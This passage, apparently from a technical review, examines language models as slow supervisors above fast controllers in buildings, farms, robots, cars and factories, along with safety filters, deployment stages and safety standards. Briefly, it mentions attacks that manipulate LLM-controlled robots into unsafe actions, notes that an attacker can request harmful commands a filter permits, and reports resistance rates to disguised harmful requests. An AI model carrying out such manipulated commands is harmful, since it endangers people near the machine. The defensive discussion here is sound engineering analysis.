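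They do suggest that a language model should compete on installation cost. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (2024) reports that the predictive controller in that other office took 10 person-months of engineering for two floors, or $100,000 at $10,000 a month. A language model supervising the system every half hour would cost about $180 a year in tokens. Some of the engineering would remain, because any controller has to be connected to the building's sensors and equipment, whose names and records are often disorganized. Neubauer and colleagues think language models are closer to being useful for sorting out those names and manuals than for running the equipment. If they are right, language models may help offices most by making predictive controllers cheap enough to install.

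### Fields and buildings the controller has never seen

General knowledge should help most where a controller has no experience of the system it controls. Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, tested this with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on a simulated wheat crop. Each day for 241 days, four agents based on the model interpreted the measurements, chose whether to water or fertilise, checked the amount, and reviewed the result of earlier decisions. Ordinary software blocked amounts outside fixed limits, and no person intervened. The paper compared the agents with a policy that had learned by trial and error on the same simulator.

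Under the conditions in which that policy had trained, it harvested 5,976 kilograms of wheat per hectare and the language model harvested 4,152. But the language model used less than 28 percent as much water and as much of each fertiliser, which could easily make it more profitable. At $200 a tonne, the smaller harvest would bring in about $365 less per hectare, while using 486 fewer kilograms of nitrogen would save $486 at $1 a kilogram.

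With different weather, soil and location, the yield was 6,519 kilograms per hectare under the language model, compared with 110 under the trained policy. The language model's result is impressive for a system with no training on the task. The trained policy's failure is less surprising, because it was trained on one place and one year's weather, repeated for roughly 4,000 seasons. With a simulator of the new place, retraining it would take under three hours on a laptop, and if the simulator were good, a predictive controller could search for the best schedule directly. The language model's advantage is therefore greatest where there is no simulator, but nobody has yet tested it under those conditions.

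Conventional controllers have trouble with unfamiliar buildings as well. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to write one controller for simulated buildings that the entrants have never seen. The organisers supply four conventional controllers for comparison, including an on/off rule and a PID controller. None of the four is best in every building and climate, so a controller that adapts could do better. Entries can't use the network, and their running time is limited to ten times that of the on/off rule. These limits effectively prevent large hosted models from making the decisions, but entrants could still use such a model to write the controller. The final deadline is in January 2027.

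A controller for a slow process takes a long time to test. A wheat field yields one result a year, and an office has one winter a year in which to test how its controller handles a cold spell. A simulator can run thousands of seasons, but only with the faults and weather that its designers thought to include. Until there are many more trials like the one in the Mitsubishi office, operators will have to limit what the model can do.

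## Putting a fast controller beneath a slow model

A slow model does less harm as a supervisor than as an in-loop policy, because the fast controller beneath it keeps running while the model computes. A wrong setting from the model can still do harm, and how much depends on the fast controller, the checks around it and what the model is allowed to change.

### One cycle of a two-speed loop

Consider a cart that delivers supplies in a hospital. About every ten seconds, a language model chooses its destination and cruising speed, while a conventional controller steers it and sets the motor speed 50 times a second. A cycle runs as follows:

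1. The software sends the model its instructions and the latest readings.
2. While the model computes, the controller keeps using the last valid setting.
3. When the answer arrives, the software checks its format, its range and the age of the readings behind it.
4. If the answer passes, the controller adopts it at the next step. If it fails, the old setting stays in force until it expires, and the controller then falls back on a safe default such as stopping.
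5. A safety filter checks every motor command, 50 times a second, and changes any that would take the cart out of its safe region.

How soon a setting should expire depends on the system being controlled. A thermostat can hold the same target for days without much harm, but a cart's cruising speed becomes unsafe when the corridor fills with people.

*Plug-and-Play LLM Knowledge Extraction for Robot Navigation* (2026) tested most of this cycle on a small wheeled robot that had to drive up to traffic signs in a maze. An ordinary program issued a speed and a turning rate every 20 milliseconds. DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, ran on the robot's computer and proposed adjusted values about five times a second. The program accepted 81 percent of the proposals and averaged each with its own command. It rejected 12 percent as too late, 5 percent as outside the speed limits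 and 2 percent as malformed. None of the proposals delayed the 20-millisecond loop.

With the model, the average stopping error fell from 24.6 to 15.9 centimetres over 60 runs per setup, half of them in simulation. Smoothing the program's commands without a model reduced it only to 21.2 centimetres, which the study takes as evidence that the model contributed knowledge of the situation. This conclusion is less certain than the timing results, because DistilGPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards and the study did not try replacing its proposals with a fixed or random speed from the permitted range. Proposals that merely happened to be slower might also have helped the robot stop accurately. The robot was also slow enough to tolerate delay well. At 6 centimetres a second, it moved about one centimetre in the 186 milliseconds the model took to answer.

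### The model as an unreliable network

Engineers have controlled machines over unreliable networks for decades. Du and Chan argue that much of their theory also applies to a language model that supervises a fast controller, because most of the model's faults have a counterpart in networked control.

| Fault of the model | Counterpart in networked control | What the fast controller has to withstand |
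|---|---|---|
| Inference takes time | Network delay | A setting that answers old measurements |
| A call fails or times out | Lost packet | The previous setting for longer than planned |
| The model writes numbers as tokens | Rounding | A setting slightly off the intended one |
| The output is false but plausible | Disturbance | A wrong setting that looks valid |

If a supervisor calls the model every half hour and 5 percent of calls fail independently, three failures in a row begin about once in 8,000 calls. But a provider's outage can last for hours, so real failures come in runs. Lost network packets also come in runs, so network engineers use models in which one loss makes the next more likely.

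Du and Chan treat a false output as a disturbance because the controller can't detect it as it can a missing packet. If the model misreads the calendar and sets the heating to 26 degrees, the message still arrives on time and in the right format. The effect on the thermostat is much like that of an open window, except that the thermostat corrects for the window but heats the room to the wrong target.

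The same theory also helps decide when to call the model. In event-triggered control, the software makes a new call only when the plant's state has changed by a set amount since the last one. That would save tokens in a quiet office, but a change that no sensor registers, such as the caretaker's promise to the choir, would not trigger a call.

### What it means for a loop to withstand disturbances

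The property that the fast loop needs is input-to-state stability. In words, the effect of a bad start dies away, and a limited disturbance causes only a limited deviation. In symbols,

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(sup ‖d‖)

Here *x* is the deviation from the target and sup ‖d‖ is the largest disturbance up to time *t*. The function β grows with the initial deviation and shrinks to zero as time passes. The function γ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the size of the disturbance.

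A heated room makes this concrete. Suppose the thermostat removes a tenth of any deviation per minute while a draught changes the temperature by *d* degrees per minute:

dx/dt = −0.1·x + d

If the draught never exceeds *D*, the solution satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|·e^(−0.1t) + 10·D

If a draught changes the temperature by up to 0.05 degrees per minute, a room that starts 3 degrees too cold will be within 0.65 degrees of its target after half an hour, and within about 0.5 degrees in the long run.

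A loop can be stable when nothing disturbs it and still lack this property. Suppose the disturbance multiplies the deviation:

dx/dt = −0.1·x + d·x

The deviation dies away when *d* is zero, but grows by about 5 percent a minute without limit when *d* stays at 0.15. An error in a controller's gain acts like *d*, because the gain multiplies the deviation. A model allowed to change only the target of a stable loop can therefore make the room too warm, but one allowed to change the gains can make the loop unstable. The pole on a hinge falls if the gain is too low or too high.

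### A template and its weak premise

Du and Chan write the model's setting θ as the ideal setting plus an error:

θ = θ* + δ

They assume that an error in the setting changes the controller's command by at most a fixed multiple of the error's size. The error then acts on the plant like any other disturbance. From this they derive a template: if the fast loop is input-to-state stable with ideal settings and the model's error is bounded, the whole system stays within a bound that grows with that error and with the time between calls to the model.

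Suppose the model's target for the heated room is never more than 2 degrees wrong. The room then ends up at most 2.5 degrees from the ideal temperature, including the half degree from the draught. If the ideal temperature can shift by a degree before the next model call, the limit rises to 3.5 degrees.

Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem, because a separate version must be proved for each system under that system's assumptions. Some supervisors don't fit the template at all, because a model that chooses between options such as heating and cooling can't make a small error in that choice. Frequent switching can also destabilise a plant that would be stable under either setting alone. According to the survey, researchers have hardly analysed switches triggered by language models.

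The bound on the error is the weakest premise. The probabilities that language models assign to their outputs don't reveal how often they err. The survey's own formula requires only that large errors be rare:

P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

In this formula, β is the largest allowed probability that the error exceeds ε. A supervisor that runs every half hour makes 17,520 calls a year. If one call in a thousand has an error above ε, there are about 18 such errors a year, and after each one the room can leave the region that the template was supposed to guarantee.

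An operator can limit the error in the model's target by accepting only targets between 17 and 22 degrees. If the ideal value is also in that range, the target can never be more than 5 degrees off, whatever the model outputs. This makes the premise true, but the guarantee comes entirely from the range check, so a better model does not tighten it. An error of 5 degrees is tolerable in an office but dangerous in an incubator for newborn babies.

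Conformal prediction can give a tighter limit. Engineers collect situations with known right answers and record how much probability the model gave each right answer. They then choose a threshold that, say, 95 percent of the right answers pass. In a new situation, the software keeps every answer above the threshold, acts if only one remains and otherwise asks a person. About 95 percent of the time, the answers it keeps will include the right one, provided the new situations resemble the old ones. A supervisor that runs every half hour would still miss the right answer two or three times a day, and moving it to a different building would invalidate the 95 percent figure. According to Du and Chan, no current method gives the uniform bound that the template requires, and almost no stability proofs exist for systems with a language model in the loop.

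### A safety filter on a cart

A safety filter takes a different approach. It leaves the model's error alone and limits what any command can do to the plant.

Suppose the hospital cart has to stay at least 20 centimetres from a wall. Let *h* be its distance from that line:

h = distance to wall − 0.2 metres

The cart is safe as long as *h* is not negative. The filter allows *h* to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

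dh/dt ≥ −α·h

If some available command always satisfies this rule, engineers call *h* a control barrier function. When the cart drives straight at the wall with speed *v*, *h* shrinks at the rate *v*, so the rule becomes

v ≤ α·h

The filter then picks the permitted speed closest to the one requested. With α at 0.5 per second, that is

v = min(requested speed, 0.5·h)

Suppose the model has set a cruising speed of 0.8 metres per second without accounting for the wall. Three metres from the wall, the limit is 1.4 metres per second, so the filter changes nothing. The filter begins to slow the cart at 1.8 metres. The limit falls to 0.5 metres per second at 1.2 metres and 0.1 at 40 centimetres. From 1.8 metres onward, *h* halves about every 1.4 seconds, so in theory the cart never crosses the line.

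The filter has to run in the fast loop. At 50 checks a second, the cart moves 1.6 centimetres between checks, which a slightly larger margin can cover. If GPT-6 Astra did the checks, at 3.3 seconds per answer, the cart would travel 2.6 metres between them.

The guarantee also depends on a correct description of the cart. To follow the rule when moving at 0.8 metres per second, the cart has to slow by 0.4 metres per second every second. On a wet floor with a heavy load, it might manage only 0.15. It would then need 2.1 metres to stop, but the filter begins to slow it 1.8 metres from the wall, so it would hit the wall at about 0.3 metres per second.

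### What the filter lets through

A safety filter enforces the limits its designers wrote down, using the measurements it receives. Several kinds of error can get past it:

- **A wrong but permitted goal.** If the model sends the cart to the wrong ward, the cart will get there without touching a wall. The filter has no information about who needs the medicine.
- **A wrong sensor reading.** Suppose the distance sensor looks through a glass wall and reads one metre too much. When the cart reaches the glass, the filter still calculates *h* as 0.8 metres and permits 0.4 metres per second.
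- **A hazard that no one specified.** A filter designed for walls will let the cart drive down a staircase. It may also stop the cart in a fire door, because nobody told it that stopping there is dangerous.

A better model could help with the first and the third, because choosing a sensible goal and noticing a staircase both require general knowledge. But it can't correct the filter's reading of the glass wall unless the software lets it slow the cart or report the fault.

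Du and Chan consider a filter indispensable partly because it helps protect against attacks. Researchers have already manipulated robots controlled by language models into unsafe physical actions. A filter stops a command to ram a wall whether the command came from an attack or a mistake. But an attacker who understands the filter can ask for a harmful action that it allows.

A system that rejects a bad command still needs a good one. Du and Chan report that systems which ask the model again after each rejection often run out of time before reaching a valid plan.

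### Tuning a controller at the operator's request

The model can also work at the pace of a human operator who approves each change. Pershing, Stone and colleagues describe such a system in *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*. It is intended for drug manufacturing, where plants need sophisticated controllers that operators may not know how to tune. An operator types a request in plain words, Google's small open model Gemma 3 turns it into new settings for a predictive controller, and the operator accepts or rejects them with a single key. The drug company Takeda supported the work, but the tests used only a desktop laboratory kit with two small heaters.

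The results showed the usual trade-off between speed and overshoot. When asked to make the first heater reach its target faster, Gemma cut a time constant from 30 seconds to 5, and the temperature overshot by about 3°C. When asked to prevent overshoot, it raised the constant to 60 seconds for both heaters, which eliminated the overshoot but slowed the heating. Gemma also issued several commands that changed nothing. These did no harm but gave the operator more to check.

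The last request shows a weakness in relying on operator approval. The operator asked for a temperature between 38 and 42°C and heater power between 20 and 70 percent. Gemma translated both ranges correctly into the available settings, and the operator approved them. The heater stayed within its limits, but the temperature briefly went above 42°C because the controller treats power limits as hard constraints and only penalizes violations of temperature limits. The 20 percent minimum may have made the overshoot worse by preventing the controller from switching the heater off. To catch this before approving the settings, the operator would have needed the expertise that the system is meant to replace.

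Pershing and colleagues present four kinds of request but report no error rate over many attempts, so the study shows that the translation can work, but not how often it fails. Their setup has an advantage over most experiments with language models in control because the predictive controller runs every five seconds whether or not anyone asks for a change.

### Robots with a slow and a fast network

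Robot companies have built the two speeds into the model itself. In Figure's *Helix*, a VLA for humanoid robots, a language model with 7 billion parameters summarises the camera image and the instruction as a list of numbers seven to nine times a second. A smaller network, with 80 million parameters, reads that list along with newer images and outputs commands for the arms, hands, head and torso 200 times a second. It uses each list for about 25 commands.

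The summary is always somewhat out of date. If each computation takes an eighth of a second, a summary can be a quarter of a second old by the time the next one replaces it. Figure trains the two networks on inputs from slightly different moments, with a gap that matches the real delay, so the fast network learns to combine an older summary with newer images.

*UniFS* (2026) puts typical rates at one to five updates a second for the slow part and 20 to 50 for the fast part. It notes that a large gap between the rates leaves the fast part working from outdated guidance, while a small gap gives up most of the saving in computation. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) argues that old guidance is usually good enough because consecutive camera images differ little, and that large adjustments come when the robot moves on to a new phase or a new object. That would make the design weakest just after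 the gripper has closed on a cup or missed it.

One remedy is to have the slow part plan ahead. In *Libra-VLA* (2026), it produces a series of rough movements for the coming period, and the fast part refines the one for the current moment. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) estimated the performance of such designs on different systems and found that how much a robot gains from two speeds also depends on its hardware and network delay.

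Balancing a robot requires a third control rate, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a 10-million-parameter network that adjusts every joint 1,000 times a second. The network learned in simulation from more than 1,000 hours of human movement and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In a video, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher for four minutes, walking while it carries dishes. Figure gives no success rate over repeated attempts.

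Such a robot can stay upright while the language model computes, which largely answers the objection about delay. The robot still does not meet Du and Chan's template, which requires a fast loop with proven stability. The learned balance controller may be more robust than the code it replaced, but Figure reports only its performance and gives no proof of stability.

Google keeps its reasoning model separate from the vision-language-action model (VLA) that moves the robot, so a developer can combine the reasoning model with different robots. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a reasoning model that plans a task, monitors the video and calls a VLA as a tool to carry out each step. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google's newest VLA in November. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports a pilot at Mercedes-Benz in which the reasoning model tracked the task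 and the VLA moved the arms and hands.

A supervisor of this kind has to recognise when a step is finished. Gemini Robotics ER 2 sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4 percent accuracy, where guessing would give about 20 percent if the levels were equally common. It was better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. But an almost full cup can overflow in that time. Hansen and Xu also report that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and restarted it when the area was clear. This is a useful extra precaution, but it can't replace a safety filter, because it works at the reasoning model's speed and depends on the model's interpretation of the video.

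### A general model above a robot policy

Two studies that combined GPT-6 Astra with the VLA π0.5 show how much the division of work between the two models matters. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai et al.) compared several arrangements on RoboDojo, using a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for that benchmark.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Astra's tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
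| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | none |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out | 5.83% | 0.387 |
| Astra alone | 15.56% | 2.560 |
| Astra reviews each action π0.5 proposes | 23.61% | 7.664 |
| Astra reviews four proposed actions at a time | 25.83% | 2.796 |
| Astra studies demonstrations first, then reviews two at a time | 54.17% | 19.335 |

The arrangement with subgoals is the closest to a true two-speed design, and it did no better than π0.5 alone. Astra could supply the next subgoal, but a good subgoal doesn't help if π0.5 can't carry it out. A thermostat is a much better controller to put beneath a supervisor because it already works well on its own.

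The success rate rose from 5.83 to 25.83 percent when Astra could accept, change or reject the proposed movements before the robot made them. Reviewing four movements at a time used about a third as many tokens as reviewing each one separately, without lowering the success rate. However, the robot had to wait for Astra after every few movements, which loses the main advantage of running at two speeds. The simulator paused during each wait, so the success rates don't reflect the delay.

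The Galbot Team tested a similar review on ten RoboDojo tasks in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. For each set of movements that π0.5 proposed, Astra either let the robot carry out the first few or replaced them with its own. Together they succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts (48 percent), while Astra alone succeeded in 13 from the same starting positions. On the public leaderboard, π0.5 alone averages about 16 percent on these tasks, but the team chose most of them because π0.5 did poorly on them.

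Combining Astra with π0.5 was also cheaper. Together they used 624.8 million tokens, or 26 million per success, while Astra alone used 1.132 billion, or 87 million per success. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, excluding cache-writing fees, a success would cost about $18 with π0.5 and $55 without it. π0.5 supplied 85.6 percent of the movement steps, so most of the remaining cost came from Astra reviewing movements that it left unchanged.

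π0.5 helped most where the movement itself was difficult. Folding clothes rose from a score of 40 to 100 with its help, and putting bottles in a bin from 36 to 100. When the task was to sort objects into categories, Astra did better alone, with 100 against 71. On RoboLab, where π0.5 had no training for the particular tasks and succeeded in only 36 percent of attempts by itself, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts alone and 46 of 50 with π0.5. A gap of three attempts could be chance, but there was clearly nothing left for π0.5 to add.

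The review can also spoil good movements, as Anthropic found when general models kept interfering with MolmoAct. In a simulated kitchen, π0.5 alone completed five of ten attempts at two tasks, setting up a coffee mug and washing lettuce. With Astra reviewing its movements, it completed none. The Galbot Team concludes that Astra has to recognise when to intervene and when to hand control back. Writing a rule for this is hard because the reviewer would need to estimate both its own chance of success and the policy's.

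The type of command the slow model sends to the fast controller also matters. In one test, Astra guided a simulated humanoid through a maze by choosing its walking speed and turning rate, while a trained controller moved the legs 50 times a second. It averaged 1,359 over only two runs, above the benchmark's threshold of 1,200, but it had been given the maze's layout. On an obstacle course, Astra had to describe the whole body's motion with 1,625 numbers for every half second. A fast controller tracked that motion, but Astra failed to reach the goal in all five attempts. The last attempt needed 250 calls of about 40 seconds each to produce 30 seconds of movement, and the simulation was paused during those calls for a total of about 2 hours 46 minutes.

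The two tests differ in more than the commands, but their results are consistent with what a supervisor can reasonably do. A walking speed stays roughly right for a second or two, and the controller below can work out the steps. A detailed description of a stride is out of date almost at once, and a small inconsistency between its numbers can make the robot fall. When a real humanoid walked up to a table under Astra's direction, the manufacturer's walking controller kept it upright during the pauses between commands.

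## What runs outside the laboratory and what approval requires

Robots and cars with language-model components already work in factories and on public roads. But companies use "deployment" for anything from a short trial to years of daily service, so the term is less informative than knowing who is present, who can stop the machine and who bears the loss when it fails.

### Demonstration, pilot and routine use

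| Stage | Who is present | Who can stop the system | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | The developers | The developers, at any moment | The developers |
| Supervised pilot | Trained staff of the customer and the developer | Staff assigned to watch it | The two companies, with a fallback ready |
| Routine deployment | Ordinary workers, residents or passers-by | Automatic safety functions and whoever is nearby | The operator, its insurer and anyone the machine harms |

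Whether a trial is a demonstration or a pilot depends less on the place than on the people involved. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes the four-legged robot Spot picking up shoes and soda cans in a living room, with Google's reasoning model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 working out what to do. The project grew out of a 2025 company hackathon, so it was a demonstration even though it took place in a home. The Mitsubishi Electric trial described earlier was a pilot because a general model set the air conditioning for seven and a half weeks in an office where people were working.

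A human supervisor offers little protection unless they can stop the machine in time. Andrew Hundt of Carnegie Mellon University raised this problem in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, and called for several layers of safeguards. If a person needs one second to notice a fault and press a button, a hospital cart moving at 0.8 metres per second travels 80 centimetres before it begins to brake.

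Supervising robots also adds to the staff's work. Hundt gives the example of Japanese care facilities that tried robots for several weeks. The staff had to look after both the robots and the patients, and they soon stopped using the robots. These robots did not use language models, but the same could happen in any pilot where someone has to supervise the machine.

### Humanoids on car production lines

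The Mercedes-Benz pilot that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 used a reasoning model above a VLA and took place on working production lines. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) names the plants as Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers.

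The robots succeeded 96 percent of the time, but 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could be from about 80 to almost 100 percent. If they succeeded in 960 of 1,000, it would be between about 95 and 97 percent. Even at 96 percent, a robot that supplied one bracket a minute would fail two or three times an hour, and somebody would have to catch each failure. Google calls the project a proof of concept, which puts it at the beginning of the pilot stage.

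BMW has published much more about its trial in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02 humanoids loaded sheet metal for a welding machine in 2025. BMW Group says the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, and that these parts went into more than 30,000 cars. Those hours equal about 125 ten-hour shifts, or half a year of weekdays, although the whole project lasted ten or eleven months.

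According to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025), the robot had to load the parts within 37 seconds and finish the whole cycle within 84. It also had to place 99 percent of the parts correctly in every shift, and the target for human interventions was zero. Figure did not release its results against these targets.

The published totals work out to an average of 150 seconds of operating time per car. This is well over 84 seconds, but it may include time the robot spent waiting for the line, so it doesn't show that the robot was too slow. At 720 parts per shift, a 99 percent success rate would mean about seven misplaced parts per shift. The most common hardware failure was in the robot's forearm, which has little room for motors, wiring and heat dissipation, a problem outside the five objections to language models.

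A general model such as GPT-6 Astra would have trouble with this job. 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), an article about the industry's first 50 days with Astra, reports an NVIDIA test in which Astra took 18.56 seconds per call when it controlled a robot directly. Two calls would take the entire 37 seconds before the robot had moved anything. The BMW trial is good evidence that humanoids can work full shifts. It is weak evidence about language models because BMW's announcement doesn't identify the software that controlled Figure 02.

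BMW takes a new robot through four steps: an assessment on paper, laboratory tests with real tasks from its plants, a short test in a plant, and then the pilot. AEON, Hexagon's wheeled humanoid robot, had its first test at the Leipzig plant in December 2025. BMW planned a second test for April 2026 and a pilot from that summer, in battery assembly and component production. BMW found that movements trained in the laboratory transferred to the production line faster than expected, but it had to involve its IT, workplace safety and logistics staff from early on.

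In June 2026, BMW announced a new job for Figure's next robot, Figure 03, which will take unsorted parts out of large containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order the line needs them (The Robot Report, *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version*, 2026). An automated vehicle then takes the parts to the workers. This job probably tolerates delay better than loading a welding machine, because a trolley can be filled in advance, so a robot that falls behind for a minute need not stop the line.

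The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) describes a shorter trial at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. A wheeled robot moved 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours, with a success rate above 90 percent. That is about 480 moves and up to 48 failures. A logistics department can handle that many failures during a supervised trial, but they would be a nuisance in daily operation.

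### Cars with a language model on board

Deployment has gone further in driving than in factory work. Waymo's robotaxis routinely carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. In December 2025, Waymo said its driving software has a fast part that processes sensor data and a slower part, a model trained with the help of Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes such as a burning car in the road. Both feed into the component that plans the route through traffic, and another component checks the plan. The language model therefore contributes to driving decisions but does not make them alone.

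In 2025 the Chinese carmaker Li Auto began putting a VLA into customers' cars as a driver-assistance system, which requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. This falls between two stages of the scale, because the company sells the system as a finished product but relies on customers for the supervision that trained staff provide in a pilot. Customers also bear part of the loss if they fail to react in time.

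Other driving models are at an earlier stage. NVIDIA has released Alpamayo 2 Super, an open 32-billion-parameter model that can interpret a road scene, explain its reasoning and output driving actions. Carmakers can build on it, but its release does not mean it is in use on the road. Williams also mentions a demonstration in which GPT-6 Astra drove a car in a parking lot. A slow model can do this because a car can stop and wait in an empty lot, whereas stopping on a motorway is dangerous.

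California has its own version of the deployment scale. A company must get a separate state permit to test its cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to offer the service to the public.

### Homes

Household robots with language models are mostly at the demonstration stage. In July 2026, Google showed an Apollo 2 that followed one spoken instruction to walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that such robots were still slow and far from ready for the home. At the time, Google DeepMind (2026) offered its reasoning model to any developer but its VLAs only to selected partners.

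Homes are difficult for robots because they lack most of the conditions that make a factory pilot manageable. A factory can fence off the robot, train everyone nearby and keep the parts in the same bins. A home has children, pets and furniture that gets moved, and nobody is employed to watch the robot. A robot that drops a pan of hot oil at home could also injure someone, whereas dropping a bracket in a factory delays work by a few seconds.

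Some companies deal with this by supervising their robots remotely. 1X, which opened orders for its $20,000 humanoid NEO in October 2025, planned to have its staff steer the robot through chores it had not yet learned. Such a robot works in a customer's home but still depends on its developer for difficult tasks, much as in a pilot. The owner also has to accept that a stranger may be looking through the robot's cameras.

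### Advice to the people who run a plant

Language models are easier to adopt in industry when they only advise. Siemens sells Industrial Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code for factory controllers and helps staff find faults. An engineer can test the code before installing it, and a technician can ignore a bad suggestion. Delay hardly matters, because staff can wait ten seconds for an explanation of an error message.

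Models can also read instruments for a person. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) presents a reasoning model that can help a robot navigate a facility and read the needle on a pressure gauge. The robot Spot already makes routine inspection rounds at BMW's Hams Hall plant in England. If a technician checks the model's readings, a misread gauge wastes a few minutes. But when software opens a valve based on a reading, the model is part of the control loop, and engineers have to treat it that way.

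A model documented as an adviser can come close to controlling the plant without anyone deciding that it should. A technician who has accepted 500 correct suggestions in a row will probably check the next one less carefully, and one who has only ten seconds to decide may not check it at all.

The table shows where the main cases stand.

| Case | Stage | What the language model does |
|---|---|---|
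| GPT-6 Astra in a parking lot | Demonstration | General model in the loop |
| Spot tidying a living room | Demonstration | Robot reasoning model plans the task |
| Mitsubishi Electric office | Supervised pilot | General model as supervisor |
| Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | Early pilot | Reasoning model tracks the work, VLA moves the arms |
| Li Auto driver assistance | On sale, with the driver supervising | VLA in the loop |
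| Waymo robotaxis | Routine deployment | One component of the driving software |
| Siemens Industrial Copilot | Routine use | Writes code and advises a person |

No general model in these cases chooses a machine's movements in routine deployment. VLAs and other specialised models have progressed further toward routine use, and models that give advice have progressed furthest.

### What a safety engineer counts as a failure

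Approval applies to a particular machine doing a particular job, and much of it concerns the machine's safety functions. A safety function is something the machine has to do to keep people from harm, such as stopping the arm when someone opens the gate of its enclosure. The international standard IEC 61508, on which many industries base their own rules, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that work continuously or often, the levels are:

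| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Less than one in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |

These rates are not comparable with the success rates in robot experiments. A robot that drops 4 percent of its brackets inside a fenced area may never have a dangerous failure, because the fence and gate switch protect people whatever the robot does. But a robot could still be unacceptable if it handles 99.99 percent of its brackets correctly and throws the rest across a room full of people.

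The numbers also cover only part of what the standard requires, because they describe random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks after years of use. Software faults are there from the start, so IEC 61508 addresses them by setting rules for how engineers develop the software. Engineers must write down exactly what the software should do, use approved methods, and review and test every part. Nobody can do this for a language model in the usual way, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters rather than from code that a reviewer could compare with a specification. The standard also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

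Designers can avoid much of the problem by keeping the model out of the safety functions. IEC 61508 permits a controller that wasn't developed to its safety rules, as long as separate safety functions deal with the hazards the controller can cause. A language model can therefore run a robot legally without meeting a safety level itself, but designers can't assume that it will have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The safety filter described earlier can serve as one of the separate functions if the filter and its sensors meet the required level.

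### Rules for robots and machines in Europe

Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation, including fences, tools and the layout of the workspace. The new edition gives more detailed requirements for individual safety functions and includes guidance, previously in a separate document, on people and robots sharing a space. Many robot safety functions have to meet a level equivalent to SIL 2, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

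The revision also added requirements for cybersecurity, which matter more when a robot takes instructions in plain language. Google tested its models with several hundred harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5 percent of them, and the older robot reasoning model ER 2 resisted 82 percent, 凤凰网 reports. This is a large improvement, but about one in 200 such requests would still work on Argon. The robot therefore needs limits that don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

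Cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button, whereas an arm bolted to the floor just stops. ISO has started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance. Wheeled robots such as AEON and the one in Erlangen avoid some of this problem, which may be one reason manufacturers like them.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the original text). Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but they must involve an independent body if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This requirement covers both safety components sold separately and systems built into a machine.

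The regulation also requires that such machines not act outside their defined task and range of movement, and that it always be possible to correct them. If software makes safety-related decisions, the machine must record data about them, and the data must be kept for a year.

The rule's wording applies most clearly to a system that keeps learning after it is sold, and less clearly to a model whose parameters were fixed before the sale. A cautious manufacturer would involve the independent body in both cases, because a fixed model that detects people can also fail in ways its developers did not foresee. The rule does not cover a language model that only chooses which bracket to pick while a conventional system protects people.

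Someone who modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties if the manufacturer did not plan for the change and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs new protection. A factory that replaces its robot's language model with a newer one could take on these duties. A manufacturer that expects updates would do better to include them in its original assessment, with limits on what any future model may do.

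### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose a company wants to make a language model part of a safety function and prove its reliability by testing alone. The target is less than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2. If dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

If the true rate were one in a million hours, a short test would probably find nothing and give a false sense of safety. To have 95 percent confidence, the company needs a test so long that a system with that rate would pass by luck only 5 percent of the time:

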